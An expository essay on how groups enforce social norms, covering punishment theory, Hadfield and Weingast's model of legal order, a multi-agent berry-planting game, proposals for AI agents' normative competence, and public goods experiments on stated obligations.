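# Explicit Rules and Social Welfare in Groups That Learn Their Norms

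## Why a group that punishes must agree on what to punish

A social norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which group members enforce by how they react to violations. People who grew up with a norm seldom need it spelled out, but newcomers and members of newly formed groups have to learn what the group approves of. They can do this by watching who gets punished or by consulting a visible statement of the rule. *Altared Environments*, a 2024 paper about artificial learning agents, argues that a group whose members do not know their own social order in advance may do better if the approved behaviour is displayed where all can consult it. In its simulation, agents that could look up the rule earned more than agents that had to infer it. Earlier theory about punishment in groups gives reasons to expect such a result.

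A sanction is any penalty that one member imposes on another for their behaviour. It can be as mild as criticism or as harsh as exclusion, and in a computer simulation it is usually a loss of points. Much of the theory concerns third-party punishment, where the punisher was not harmed by the act, as when a villager scolds a stranger for taking water from somebody else's ditch. A group's classification institution is whatever determines which acts are punishable, a term from a 2012 model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast. The institution may be implicit. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who honk at a car that will not let others merge. No official tells them to honk, yet any of them could state the norm. A chief, a council of elders or a court is an explicit classification institution, and it is authoritative if members follow it when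 they decide what to do and whom to punish.

Norms matter most in mixed-motive games, where the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Every farmer along an irrigation canal wants it clear of silt but would rather the others did the digging. A farmer who takes the water without digging is free riding, which means enjoying a group benefit without contributing one's share. Sarkar and colleagues say that a player faces a cooperation dilemma if that player could earn more by departing from the combination of strategies that maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs while the others keep to it. The usual measure of social welfare is the sum or average of payoffs. Either can rise while some members lose, so a study that reports only the total doesn't show how the members shared it.

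Several experiments on this subject use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents share an environment and learn by trial and error. The agents start with no knowledge of the game and come to repeat the actions that earned them rewards.

### Many arrangements that hold, and no way to pick one

Suppose a farmer gains 3 this season by staying home on digging day, and the neighbours respond by withholding help worth 1 in every later season. A farmer who cares only about the present stays home. If the farmer instead values each season at three quarters of the one before, the losses are 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42 and so on, which add up to 3 and exactly cancel the gain. A more patient farmer does better by digging.

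This is the reasoning behind the folk theorem. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a standard version of it in 1986. If a game repeats indefinitely and the players are patient enough, threats of punishment can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including every cooperative one. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone.

Punishment can sustain many different arrangements. The threat that gets farmers to dig on the first day of spring would work just as well for the tenth day, for a rule that only the young dig, or for a rule that everyone digs twice as much as the canal needs. Patience and punishment explain how a group can keep an arrangement, but not which one it will keep. Economists call this second question equilibrium selection.

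Sarkar and colleagues add a second game to the original, the sanction game, in which each player chooses which acts to treat as punishable. Once people are willing to punish, the problem of getting them to cooperate becomes one of getting them to punish the same acts, and the sanction game has many equilibria. An institution can solve this problem by announcing which acts are punishable, if the announcement produces what the game theorist Robert Aumann called a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone acts on a shared signal and no one gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. A traffic light works this way because a driver who ignores it while others obey it is in danger.

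### Who bothers to punish, and for what

Threats work only if somebody carries them out, and doing so is a burden. A farmer who digs but never scolds the shirkers gets the clean canal and avoids the quarrels. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) calls such people second-order free riders. They do better than the punishers, so if people drift towards whatever benefits them most, the punishers disappear and soon the diggers do as well. Punishing the non-punishers only moves the problem up a level, because people can skip that chore too. Yet people do punish, and in laboratory games they pay to do it even when nobody is watching or when they will never meet the target again, as the 2019 review *Punishment* points out.

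Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the effects of punishment in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Krasnow, Delton and colleagues describe the paper's two models in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015). In the first, free riders start to cooperate after being punished. If punishing never brings the individual punisher a net benefit, punishment and cooperation both die out; if it does, the population settles into a mixture of punishers, free riders and cooperators who do not punish. In the second, punishers also punish cooperators who fail to punish. Punishment could then keep any behaviour stable, including cooperation. A member surrounded by people who punish both rule-breakers and those who let rule-breakers off does best to follow the rule and enforce it, whatever it is.

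Someone at the top of the chain must still punish without fear of being punished for failing to. Henrich and Boyd explain how this can happen by assuming that people copy those who do well and also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. Without punishment, conformity could sustain cooperation only if it carried more than half the weight in social learning, and at that strength no useful new behaviour could spread. Sustaining punishment takes much less conformity because, in a group where almost everyone cooperates, there is almost nobody to punish. A member who never punishes therefore gains almost nothing over those who do, and a slight tendency to copy the majority is enough to cancel that advantage.

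The model can be used to calculate how faint conformity can be and still keep punishment in place. Let *e* be the chance that a well-meaning member makes a mistake, φ the amount a punisher loses by punishing, ρ the amount the person punished loses, and *N* the size of the group. With a single layer of punishment, conformity needs a weight of roughly *e*φ/ρ. If the error rate is 1 per cent and the punisher loses half as much as the target, the required weight is 0.005. Each added layer of punishing non-punishers multiplies that weight by *Ne*, which is 0.2 for a group of twenty, so two layers need 0.001 and three need 0.0002. As long as *Ne* is below 1, some finite number of layers brings the required weight below whatever conformity people actually have. The top layer then sustains the one beneath it, and so on down to cooperation itself.

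The bottom step has a condition of its own. For a member deciding whether to cooperate, Henrich and Boyd calculate the advantage of cooperating over free riding as

(1 − *e*) × [*N* × *p* × (1 − *e*) × ρ − *C*],

where *C* is the cost of cooperating and *p* is the share of members who punish free riders. The benefit that cooperation brings to the group appears nowhere in this expression. It cancels out, because free riders receive the same share of it as everyone else. The condition is therefore identical for a practice that feeds the group, a practice that does nothing and a practice that harms it, and this is the "anything else" of the 1992 title in algebraic form. Agreement on a rule does not make the rule good. A village that unanimously punishes anyone who digs less than twice what the canal needs will have obedient, tired farmers and no more water than before.

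Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that their model has a second equilibrium, in which nobody cooperates and nobody punishes, and that nothing within a single group favours the cooperative equilibrium over this one. They argue that selection happens through contact between groups. Members of cooperative groups earn more, and outsiders imitate people who earn more, so the better arrangements spread. That may well be how good norms prevailed over long stretches of history, but it offers little help to a group that has just settled on a bad rule and has no neighbours to copy.

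Krasnow and colleagues think theorists turned to competition between groups too soon. In their simulations, which ran for 10,000 generations with groups of 5 to 25, cooperation and punishment evolved through individual advantage alone. Agents punished only some free riders some of the time, a punished agent cooperated from then on whenever its punisher was present, and agents could move among overlapping groups instead of staying in one for life. This challenges the account that punishment evolved through competition between groups. It is a weaker challenge to the "anything else" result. Agents in these simulations could not punish cooperators, so the simulations cannot show whether punishment would have sustained a useless or harmful rule just as well.

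In another line of work, agreement matters to the punisher as well as to the violator. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) observe in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that earlier models had members punish independently, whereas people often gang up on free riders when doing so is worthwhile. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports critics' complaint that costly punishment by lone third parties is rare in small-scale societies. It suggests that punishers might wait until others are ready to punish the same violator, because they then avoid bearing much of the burden alone. But a member can count on others to join in only if they condemn the same act.

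### Four witnesses and three rules

A small example shows how much disagreement weakens punishment. A violator gains 5 by breaking a rule. Four members witness each act, and each sanction reduces the violator's payoff by 2. There are three candidate rules, and the act breaks one of them.

If each witness enforces one of the three rules at random, each has a one-third chance of punishing this act. The expected penalty is 4 × 1/3 × 2 = 2.67, so the violator still gains 2.33 on average. If all four witnesses enforce one stated rule, the penalty is 4 × 2 = 8 and the violator loses 3. Both cases have the same number of witnesses, and the witnesses are equally strict.

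This is Henrich and Boyd's condition without errors. The penalty deters a violation when the number of witnesses, times the share who punish this particular act, times the loss each sanction imposes, exceeds the gain from the violation. Here the share has to be above 5/8. Cutting the candidate rules from three to two would not be enough, since it would raise the expected penalty only to 4. With three rules, enough witnesses happen to choose the relevant one to make the penalty exceed the gain only one time in nine.

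The confusion also hurts the punishers. While violations still benefit the violator, they continue, and witnesses impose an average of 1.33 sanctions per violation for as long as the group lasts. Under a single rule, only mistakes are left to punish. If sanctioning harms the punisher at all, the group with three rules suffers more of that harm and gets less from enforcement.

All of this assumes that members are willing to enforce whatever rule is stated, though the result can hold even if some are reluctant. If some members enforce the stated rule and the rest keep choosing among the three rules at random, the penalty deters only if the first group makes up more than about 44 per cent of members.

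Willingness to punish may also depend on what the rule demands. The finding of one 2024 experiment is in its title, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. If that holds generally, people would readily enforce a stated rule against free riding but might not enforce one about something arbitrary. The example also assumes that potential violators obey only when the penalty outweighs the gain. Henrich and Boyd doubt this. They mention Americans who pay more tax than fear of the penalty would explain, and in their model conformity can make up the difference when sanctions alone are not enough.

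### The berry game

Researchers often use the game Allelopathic Harvest to study how these problems arise among learning agents. Köster, McKee and colleagues studied it with 24 players and five colours of berry in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). The version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning, has 16 players and three colours of berry: red, green and blue.

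Players walk around a map of berry patches. Eating a ripe berry gives a reward of 1, or 2 if it is the player's preferred colour, and players differ in which colour they prefer. A player can also replant an unripe berry in any colour, which gives no reward and takes time away from eating. Berries ripen faster as the most common colour's share of the map grows, though the exact formula varies. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), each berry's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of berries of its own colour on the map. *Altared Environments* instead makes the ripening rate proportional to the most common colour's share. When three colours have equal shares, berries under both formulas ripen at a third of the speed they would in a monoculture, where the whole map is one colour.

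Ripening speed matters more than taste. If a monoculture yields 1 berry per unit of time, an even mix of three colours yields 1/3. Even if every berry from the mix goes to a player who prefers its colour, the reward is 2 × 1/3 = 0.67, while a monoculture in a colour that everyone dislikes gives 1. So every player is better off with any monoculture than with none, but each would like it to be in their own colour. This is a coordination problem in which the players' preferences conflict. Game theorists call the two-player version Bach or Stravinsky, in which a couple would rather go to a concert together than apart but disagree about which concert.

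Players also have a reason to free ride, because everyone gains from a more uniform map but only those who plant do the work. Köster and colleagues separated this problem from disagreement over colour by changing the starting conditions. When all 24 players had the same taste and the map began with equal numbers of five colours, the players had no reason to disagree over colour, but the group still stalled when about 58 per cent of the berries matched. Beyond that point, a player did better to eat and let others plant. When the researchers split the players into four equal groups with different tastes, rewards fell further and players spent more time zapping one another with a beam that temporarily removes its target from the game.

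The game also lets nearby players see roughly who has planted what, and who has been eating without planting. In the version that Köster and colleagues built, a player who plants takes on the colour just planted, and in *Melting Pot 2.0* eating sometimes turns the player white again.

In the berry patch, the three candidate rules are "plant only red", "plant only green" and "plant only blue". With the four witnesses present, a player who plants any one colour breaks two of these rules and faces an expected penalty of 4 × 2/3 × 2 = 5.33. The penalty is the same for all three colours, so the sanctions give players no reason to choose one over another. A player who plants nothing breaks all three rules and faces the full penalty of 8. Punishers who disagree about the colour could therefore still discourage free riding, but they would penalise planters heavily without producing a monoculture.

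A group can agree on a colour that none of its members prefers. In one run, Köster and colleagues gave every player a taste for red and started the map as a yellow monoculture. Each player would have received twice the reward per berry on a red map, but no single player could gain by starting to replant, so the group stayed with yellow. Total reward also does not show how unequally players with different tastes are rewarded. A red monoculture gives a reward of 2 per berry to players who like red and 1 to the rest. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) studies unfairness between players in a version of the game with two taste groups, where half of each group can move only every second turn.

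Groups in this game can also reach a convention without a statement to guide them. In longer training runs, Köster and colleagues divided the 24 players into groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, with the largest preferring red. At first each group planted its preferred colour. Then the players who preferred blue began planting red, and later those who preferred yellow did too. Total planting fell steadily, which suggests that the players had spent much of the early period undoing one another's work.

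## A model of two buyers who must boycott the same seller

The players in the berry patch disagreed about which colour to plant, but they could all see what colour a berry was. People who trade with one another may disagree about whether anybody did wrong. A buyer may think a delivery came late, while the seller thinks it came within the usual time and a bystander doesn't know what they agreed. In *What is Law?* (2011), the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast model people who see things this differently and must still act together to punish wrongdoing, at a loss to themselves, without police or courts. They show that a public institution with no power to enforce anything can get people to do this if it has certain features.

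Two buyers, A and B, can each order one good from the same seller in every period. A buyer pays the price *P* in advance and values a proper delivery at *V*. Delivering properly costs the seller *c*. With probability θ, the seller can save that cost by delivering in a way that the buyer will regard as a breach of contract. Such a delivery is worth nothing to the buyer, and the seller keeps the payment. Everyone sees every delivery, but a buyer can respond to a bad one only by refusing to buy in the next period. Each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before.

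Each buyer has a private standard, which Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic, for what counts as a breach. Suppose everyone accepts delivery within ten days except B, who has found a way to run a factory with almost no stock and needs goods on the exact day. The seller can't foresee all of B's objections, and A can't tell whether B's complaint is reasonable, so the buyers can't simply agree to boycott whenever one of them feels cheated.

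The buyers can instead follow a third party that classifies any delivery, to either buyer, as wrongful or not. Hadfield and Weingast call its system of reasoning a common logic, or *R*. Their examples include English common law, rabbinical teachings, the customs of a village as its elders state them, and the Archbishop of Hamburg. *R* includes rules and procedures, such as who may give evidence and who decides, but no means of punishing anyone.

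### Why one boycott is not enough

Condition 1 of the model is that a boycott by both buyers deters the seller and a boycott by one does not. This is true when

δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ).

Let *V* be 100, *P* 60 and δ 0.9. The seller's cost must then be between 28.4 and 38.6. Below that range, the victim could deter the seller alone, and above it, even both buyers together could not. If the cost is 35, an honest sale earns the seller 25, so losing one in the next period costs 22.5 in present value. Cheating a buyer saves 35. The seller therefore comes out 12.5 ahead if only the victim boycotts, but loses 45, more than the amount saved, if both buyers do.

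Without a joint boycott, the seller cheats at every opportunity. If θ is 0.3, a buyer pays 60 every time and gets a good worth 100 seven times in ten. The buyer still gains 10 per purchase on average, so both buyers keep buying.

### What each buyer needs from the rule

Bad deliveries cost each buyer an average of 30 per period. How much of this *R* can save depends on the overlap, *r*, which is the share of the deliveries the buyer would condemn that *R* also condemns. At an overlap of 0.5, an enforced *R* saves the buyer 15 per period.

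In the 2011 version of the model, the buyers establish *R* as follows. After the seller makes a delivery that is wrongful under *R*, A boycotts in period 1 and announces that *R* is the reason. In period 2, A boycotts again and B decides whether to join. If B joins, the seller concludes that it will lose two sales if it violates *R*, and from period 3 onwards it cheats only in ways that are not wrongful under *R*.

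B, the joiner, gives up one purchase. A, the first mover, gives up two and does not know whether B will follow. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimation, that B joins. The minimum overlaps are

joiner: *r* ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × *K*

first mover: *r* ≥ (1/*p*) × [(1 − δ²)/δ²] × *K*

where *K* = (1 − θ)/θ − *P*/(θ*V*). *K* is the value of a purchase from a seller who cheats freely, divided by what the cheating costs the buyer. With θ at 0.3 it is 10/30, or one third. Hadfield and Weingast call the first mover's requirement Condition 2 and the joiner's Condition 3.

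Simple arithmetic gives the same figures. B gives up a purchase worth 10 and gains 30*r* in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain repeated in every later period is worth nine times the same gain today, so B's gain is worth 270*r* and B joins if the overlap is at least 0.04. A gives up 10 now and 10 next period, worth 19 today. If B joins, A's gain is worth 243*r*. The chance of that is 0.5, so A's expected gain is half as much, and A needs an overlap of about 0.16. Both requirements are low, so a two-period boycott would be worthwhile for A even if the rule caught only one in six of the deliveries A objects to.

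The result changes when cheating is rare. If θ is 0.1, the average purchase from an undeterred seller is worth 30, so boycotting costs three times as much. A buyer also gains less by deterring the seller, because cheating costs the buyer only 10 per period. The joiner now needs an overlap of 0.33. With a 0.5 chance that B joins, the first mover needs an overlap of 1.41, which is impossible because no rule can condemn more than all of the deliveries a buyer objects to. A therefore never starts a boycott, even though B would have joined, and the seller keeps cheating.

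If A puts the chance that B will join at 0.9, the overlap the first mover needs falls to 0.78. Even if the rule matched A's judgement perfectly, A would need to put that chance at 0.70 or higher. A visible statement could help a group in this way, because people who know that others consult the same source have better reason to expect them to join in when they punish. Patience also lowers the overlap the first mover needs, to 0.65 when the chance of joining is back at 0.5 and δ is 0.95.

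Proposition 1 puts the pieces together. If all three conditions hold, the buyers and the seller can be in an equilibrium in which:

- A starts the boycott and B joins it, as described above;
- after that, both buyers boycott for one period whenever *R* condemns a delivery to either of them, as long as *R* still serves them well enough;
- the seller cheats freely until the joint boycott takes place, and afterwards avoids the deliveries that *R* condemns;
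- everyone takes a missed boycott as a sign that *R* no longer serves the buyer who missed it.

Hadfield and Weingast prove that this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each player does as well as possible given their beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with how the players act. In the version they published in 2012, they removed the first mover and assumed that each buyer starts out expecting the other to probably boycott. This simplifies the proof but removes the part of the model that shows why a workable order might never begin.

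Part of the buyers' gain comes from the seller. When θ is 0.3 and the overlap is 0.5 for both buyers, each buyer earns 25 per period instead of 10, while the seller earns 5.25 less from each of them. The total payoff of all three rises by 19.5 per period. But the group loses three sales while setting up the order, each of which would have been worth 45.5 to buyer and seller together. Without discounting, the group needs seven periods of order to make up for those lost sales.

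### Why punish a wrong done to somebody else

Suppose the order is in place and the seller mistakenly makes a delivery to B that is wrongful under *R*. A has lost nothing. Boycotting will make A give up a purchase and will not undo the harm to B.

Boyd and Richerson solved a similar problem by having people punish those who fail to punish. Hadfield and Weingast reject that solution because they find it hard to give a reason for such a strategy without already assuming the equilibrium, and because people who disagree about what counts as a wrong will also disagree about when somebody has failed to punish one.

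Their own answer is that a boycott conveys information. A's circumstances change, so a rule that suited A last year may not suit A now, and only A knows whether it does. If A keeps buying after a delivery that *R* condemns, B concludes that A has abandoned *R* and that there will be no more joint boycotts, so B stops boycotting too. The seller draws the same conclusion and goes back to cheating both buyers.

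With the numbers above, if A skips the boycott, it gains a purchase worth 10 but ends an arrangement that gives it an extra 15 in every later period, worth 135 today. A therefore boycotts on B's behalf out of self-interest. Neither buyer in the model cares about fairness or about the other buyer.

The argument depends on how much people infer from a single missed boycott. If B were willing to overlook one, A could skip one without consequences. It also depends on there being only two buyers, both of them essential. In a town of a hundred buyers where fifty are enough for an effective boycott, one absence is weak evidence about whether the order still holds, and the second-order free riding that Henrich and Boyd described becomes tempting again. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that they have not solved this problem. They expect the mechanism to work in larger groups if only a few members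 can punish any given violation, because others would still notice if one of those few did not take part.

### What the institution has to be like

Many philosophers of law hold that laws should be general, public, clear and stable. Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that rules without such qualities hardly count as law. Hadfield and Weingast reach a similar list of qualities by asking what would make a self-interested buyer willing to boycott a seller.

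Generality comes most directly from the mathematics. Both buyers have a minimum overlap, so *R* must deal with the situations of both. A can propose rules that favour A, but if they offer B nothing, B's overlap is zero and B keeps buying. A also cannot tailor rules to B, because A does not know B's standard. Broad rules, such as one about late deliveries in general, are more likely to cover whatever B cares about. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) uses the term "universality" for the requirement that the rules address the interests of everyone who must take part in the punishment.

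Stability matters because buyers who join a boycott lose at first and gain only later. The seller only needs the rules to stay the same between choosing how to deliver and facing the buyers' response, but the buyers need them to last much longer. Suppose θ is 0.1 and B's overlap is 0.5. B gives up 30 by joining the boycott and then gains 5 per period, so B needs eleven periods to recover the loss. If B expects the rules to change before then, B has no reason to join.

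The buyers and the seller must also interpret the rules in the same way. The seller in the example stays honest only if each buyer is at least 78 per cent likely to boycott after a violation. If the rules were so vague that each buyer missed a quarter of the violations, the seller would cheat again. Vagueness also makes the signal unreliable, because B can no longer tell whether A has abandoned *R* or interpreted it differently. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that somebody must have final authority over what *R* means, a role they call authoritative stewardship. A supreme court has this role in many countries, and an official called the Law Speaker had it in medieval Iceland.

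Openness is needed because nobody can list every case in advance. B may be the first person to depend on delivery on the exact day. Before committing to *R*, B wants to know that when such a case arises, there will be a hearing where B can explain why the delay did so much harm. The reasoning must also be public, so that A and the seller can learn from the decision what to expect next time.

Impersonal reasoning means that the same facts lead to the same classification no matter who applies the rules. If the classification depended on that person's mood or interests, the buyers would have to predict those as well. This is also why A can't offer A's own judgement as *R*. B would have to ask A about every delivery, and A would have a stake in the answers.

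These derivations differ in strength. The need to serve both buyers follows from the equations, which assume that *R* is public, stable and clear. The case for openness and impersonal reasoning is an informal argument about what would happen in a richer model. Hadfield and Weingast say they have shown that clarity is sufficient for order, but not how much ambiguity an order could withstand. *What is Law?*, a short summary of the work from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes its aim as an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction. The work shows that such an order is possible, but not that groups with these institutions do better than groups without them.

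### The buyer nobody needs

In the model, a buyer is assured of protection only if the others need that buyer's help. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer, C. If A and B can still deter the seller alone, *R* does not have to serve C at all. For example, if A and B were members of an elite and C were a peasant, the rules could treat a bad delivery as wrongful only when the victim belonged to the elite, and A and B would still enforce them.

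In the example with θ at 0.3 and an overlap of 0.5, A and B would each earn 25 per period and C would still earn 10. The buyers' total would rise from 30 to 60, so a study that measured only the total would show a large improvement. Extending the rules to C would raise the total to 75, but A and B have no reason to extend them.

C's position improves if the other buyers come to depend on C. Suppose that after a violation the seller can sell to only two of the three buyers, and each pair is equally likely. Any of the three might then be needed for a boycott, so the rules have to serve all of them. C gains protection because C can hurt the seller, regardless of how good C's claim to protection is.

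### What the model leaves out

Hadfield and Weingast do not explain where *R* comes from or how A chooses it from the alternatives. They also hold the price fixed, so buyers cannot demand a discount from a seller with a bad record.

The model also leaves out false accusations. A buyer might threaten to complain about a good delivery in order to extract money from the seller. Hadfield and Weingast rule this out by assuming that if a buyer is satisfied with a delivery, the other buyer never hears about it and no boycott follows. Because a boycott can then only follow a delivery that the victim really objects to, the buyers never enforce a pointless or harmful rule. This assumption is the only reason the model cannot reproduce Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can sustain almost anything.

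Game theory can show how obeying the law may be compatible with self-interest. But *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017) argues that it cannot predict which cooperative equilibrium people will end up in, and so cannot explain how actual legal systems emerge and change, or why they take the forms they do. The article discusses two other books, but its main objection applies to this model as well.

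With θ at 0.3, any set of rules with an overlap of at least 0.16 for A and 0.04 for B can support an order, and a vast number of rule sets meet that standard. The same buyers and seller could also remain in disorder forever. The berry patch has the same problem, since a red rule, a green rule and a blue rule could each support an order.

The model limits which rules buyers will enforce. Hadfield and Weingast point out that earlier accounts of law as a coordinating signal are compatible with a consistent dictatorship, because each person benefits from following the signal once others do. That holds for a traffic light, but a boycott costs the buyer money and is worth joining only if the rules protect that buyer often enough. The content of the rules therefore matters, and more so when cheating is rare. With θ at 0.1 and a 0.9 chance that B joins, the rules must cover 78 per cent of what A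 objects to and 33 per cent of what B objects to. If the two buyers' standards are too far apart, there may be no set of rules that satisfies both. Bribery can have the same result, and so can doubt about whether others will follow the new rules or the old ones.

This answers part of the objection, because the model can identify rules that would fail and shows why a rule-giver who depends on volunteers must offer them something. But it does not predict which of the remaining rules a group will adopt, and Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that they do not explain how to build a legal order where none exists. Anyone studying whether stating a rule helps a group therefore has to take the choice of rule as given or investigate it separately.

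### When custom stops being enough

By 2026 Hadfield and two computer scientists had restated the theory in more general terms, with more attention to why a group would need an explicit institution. For most of human history people lived in small bands, and as far as anthropologists can tell from recent foragers, these bands had no formal leaders. They settled what was acceptable by talking, and often punished offenders in the same conversation by mocking and criticising them. Classification in such a band was implicit, so an outsider could learn what counted as acceptable only by watching or asking.

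Growth puts this arrangement under strain. As people specialise and trade, they do more kinds of things and come from more varied backgrounds, so they run into situations that custom never covered and disagree more often about the ones it did. Hadfield calls this a demand for law, meaning a demand for an identifiable person or body that can settle unclear cases and fill gaps in custom, so that everyone keeps punishing the same acts. In the model, the two buyers' private standards drift apart and a missed boycott becomes harder to interpret.

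An identifiable source also makes it easier to change the rules. In a group that relies on custom, the rule is what people do and expect. Somebody who stops enforcing an outdated custom looks the same as somebody who has given up on the order, and others may then give up too. A group that relies on a legislature or a court can switch together when that source announces a new rule. People who once drove without seat belts began to wear them, and businesses that had turned customers away because of their race had to serve them, while the rest of the legal order continued.

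This is compatible with the need for stability, which applies to the buyers' confidence that *R* will keep serving them rather than to each rule. A rule can change without weakening that confidence if the change comes from the recognised source, follows known procedures, and applies to future conduct. Too many changes would still destroy it, because buyers would no longer expect to recover the cost of a boycott.

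An explicit institution does not always have this power. Hadfield and fellow researchers found evidence of its limits among the Turkana, a pastoralist people in Kenya. Turkana elders can classify new situations but have little or no ability to change long-standing customary norms. A group may therefore accept an authority's decisions on matters that custom does not cover, but ignore those that contradict a clear custom.

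### Buyers that are not people

The 2026 restatement was written with artificial agents in mind, which companies increasingly use to choose suppliers, sign contracts and hire staff. Hadfield and the co-authors argue that such agents will need to take part in punishment as well as obey the rules. In the two-buyer model, suppose an agent replaces B and always buys from the cheapest supplier, regardless of how the seller treats others. The seller now has only A's boycott to fear. That would cost it 22.5, less than the 35 it saves by cheating, so it starts cheating again. A has lost its protection even though the agent has broken no rule.

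To take part, an agent needs what they call normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. They measure it by comparing the agent with one that knows the group's rules and penalties from the start. The agent is competent to within ε if its expected payoff, averaged over the groups it might enter, is at most ε below the informed agent's. They measure compliance separately, by how many more punishable acts the agent commits than it would in the group's equilibrium, with later acts counting for less. The distinction matters because an agent that breaks rules whenever nobody is likely to notice could earn a great deal, and so score well on competence but badly on compliance.

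The first measure also quantifies the harm done by hidden rules. When newcomers can discover a rule only by violating it and suffering the penalty, even the most intelligent agent cannot bring ε down to zero. Suppose a newcomer to the berry patch knows that the group enforces one of three colours but not which one, and can find out only by planting. On average the newcomer plants one wrong colour before finding the right one. If four witnesses each impose a sanction of 2, the average loss is 8, and the newcomer faces penalties again whenever the colour changes. A posted rule would prevent the whole loss. Watching others get punished could prevent much of it too, if there are still offenders to watch.

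Even a stated rule leaves some cases hard to decide. Hadfield and co-authors imagine an agent that picks suppliers for a large retailer. One supplier has lost a tax case in a lower court, and another employs a salesperson whose emails disparage a racial group. Communities that value free speech and communities that value civility might disagree about whether the agent should stop buying from them, and the retailer's instructions about price and quality don't settle the question.

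They propose creating public bodies that software can consult in such cases. Panels of citizens or experts would write down the standards and classify example cases, which developers could use to train their agents. An agent that met an unclear case could send a query and receive a ruling, either from a human jury or from a prediction of what the jury would decide. A trade association could run such a body for members who choose to join, and a government could run one for matters of law. The community, not the AI developers, would decide how to select the panels. This partly answers the question of where *R* comes from, but it assumes a community that already agrees on how to choose its panels.

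## Experiments with people: stating an obligation and choosing penalties

The third party in Hadfield and Weingast's model only classifies deliveries, and the buyers do the punishing. In everyday life, classifying conduct and punishing it usually go together, as when a town posts a speed limit and fines drivers who exceed it, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect on drivers is due to the sign rather than the fine. Experimenters can separate the two by changing what they ask people to do while keeping the penalties the same, or by letting people penalise one another without telling them what deserves a penalty.

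Most of these experiments use the public goods game. In the version in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four people each receive 20 tokens and decide, without seeing the others' choices, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put in nothing. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and earns the group 1.6 in total.

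If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project pays 24 to each of the four players, and the fourth also keeps the original 20, for a total of 44. A player who free rides earns 12 tokens more than by contributing everything, whatever the others do.

In some sessions the players then see what each of the others contributed and can assign deduction points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Suppose the three contributors each assign three points to the free rider. The free rider's earnings drop from 44 tokens to 17, and each contributor's drop from 24 to 21. Free riding is no longer profitable, but the penalties have destroyed 36 tokens, leaving the group with a total of 80, the same as if nobody had contributed. A study that reports only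 contributions omits this loss. The group benefits from the penalties only if the free rider contributes in later rounds, or if the threat alone is enough to make players contribute.

A selfish player who expects no punishment contributes nothing. *Lois et normes* (Fluet and Galbiati, 2015), a survey of experiments on laws and norms, reports that real players usually contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens if they play once. In repeated games they start at about that level and then contribute less and less. The usual explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to do so. One experiment in the survey classified 55 per cent of players as conditional cooperators and 22 per cent as free riders. With enough conditional cooperators, the game has several equilibria, and which one a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another.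 A stated rule could help by changing those expectations, even if the penalty for ignoring it is trivial.

### A higher minimum with the same incentives

In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (2007), Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova tested this by telling participants that each was required to contribute a minimum amount, although they remained free to contribute less. They used random audits so that they could change the minimum without changing anyone's financial incentive to contribute. Each participant had a 1 in 12 chance of being audited. An audited participant paid 1.2 tokens for every token of shortfall below the minimum, or received 1.2 tokens for every token contributed above it.

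On average, then, each extra token a player contributed gained them 0.1 tokens through the audits, whatever the minimum was, and another 0.3 from the project. Since this total of 0.4 was less than the token they gave up, a selfish player would give nothing under any minimum. The design needed the reward because, with a penalty alone, someone who was giving 10 tokens would have had a financial reason to give more under a minimum of 16, but not under a minimum of 4.

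The participants were 108 students at the University of Siena, who played once in groups of six with 20 tokens each. With no minimum, they contributed 8.3 tokens on average. With a minimum of 4, they contributed 9.4, more than twice the minimum but not significantly different from the average without one. A minimum of 16 raised the average to 15.1. Ignoring the audits, contributions at these levels give each member 26.6 tokens with no minimum, 27.5 with the low one and 32.0 with the high one, out of a possible 36.

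Galbiati and Vertova also asked participants what they expected the others to give. The answers averaged 9.4 with no minimum, 8.7 with the low one and 14.7 with the high one, so the high minimum raised expectations. They then asked how much each participant would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. This question specifies what the others give, so expectations can't affect the answers. The average answer still rose with the minimum, from 7.8 to 10.3 to 12.6. Galbiati and Vertova conclude that the stated obligation also made people more willing to cooperate. Some participants may have wanted to please the experimenter who set the minimum, and the design can't separate that from a change in what they thought was right.

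Stating an obligation has less effect when people play repeatedly. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008), Galbiati and Vertova again held the incentives fixed and found that different minimums led to significantly different average contributions, so the statement itself changed behaviour. But contributions still declined over time, at a rate that depended on the minimum. Unexpectedly raising the minimum increased contributions for a while, but lowering it did not alter the downward trend.

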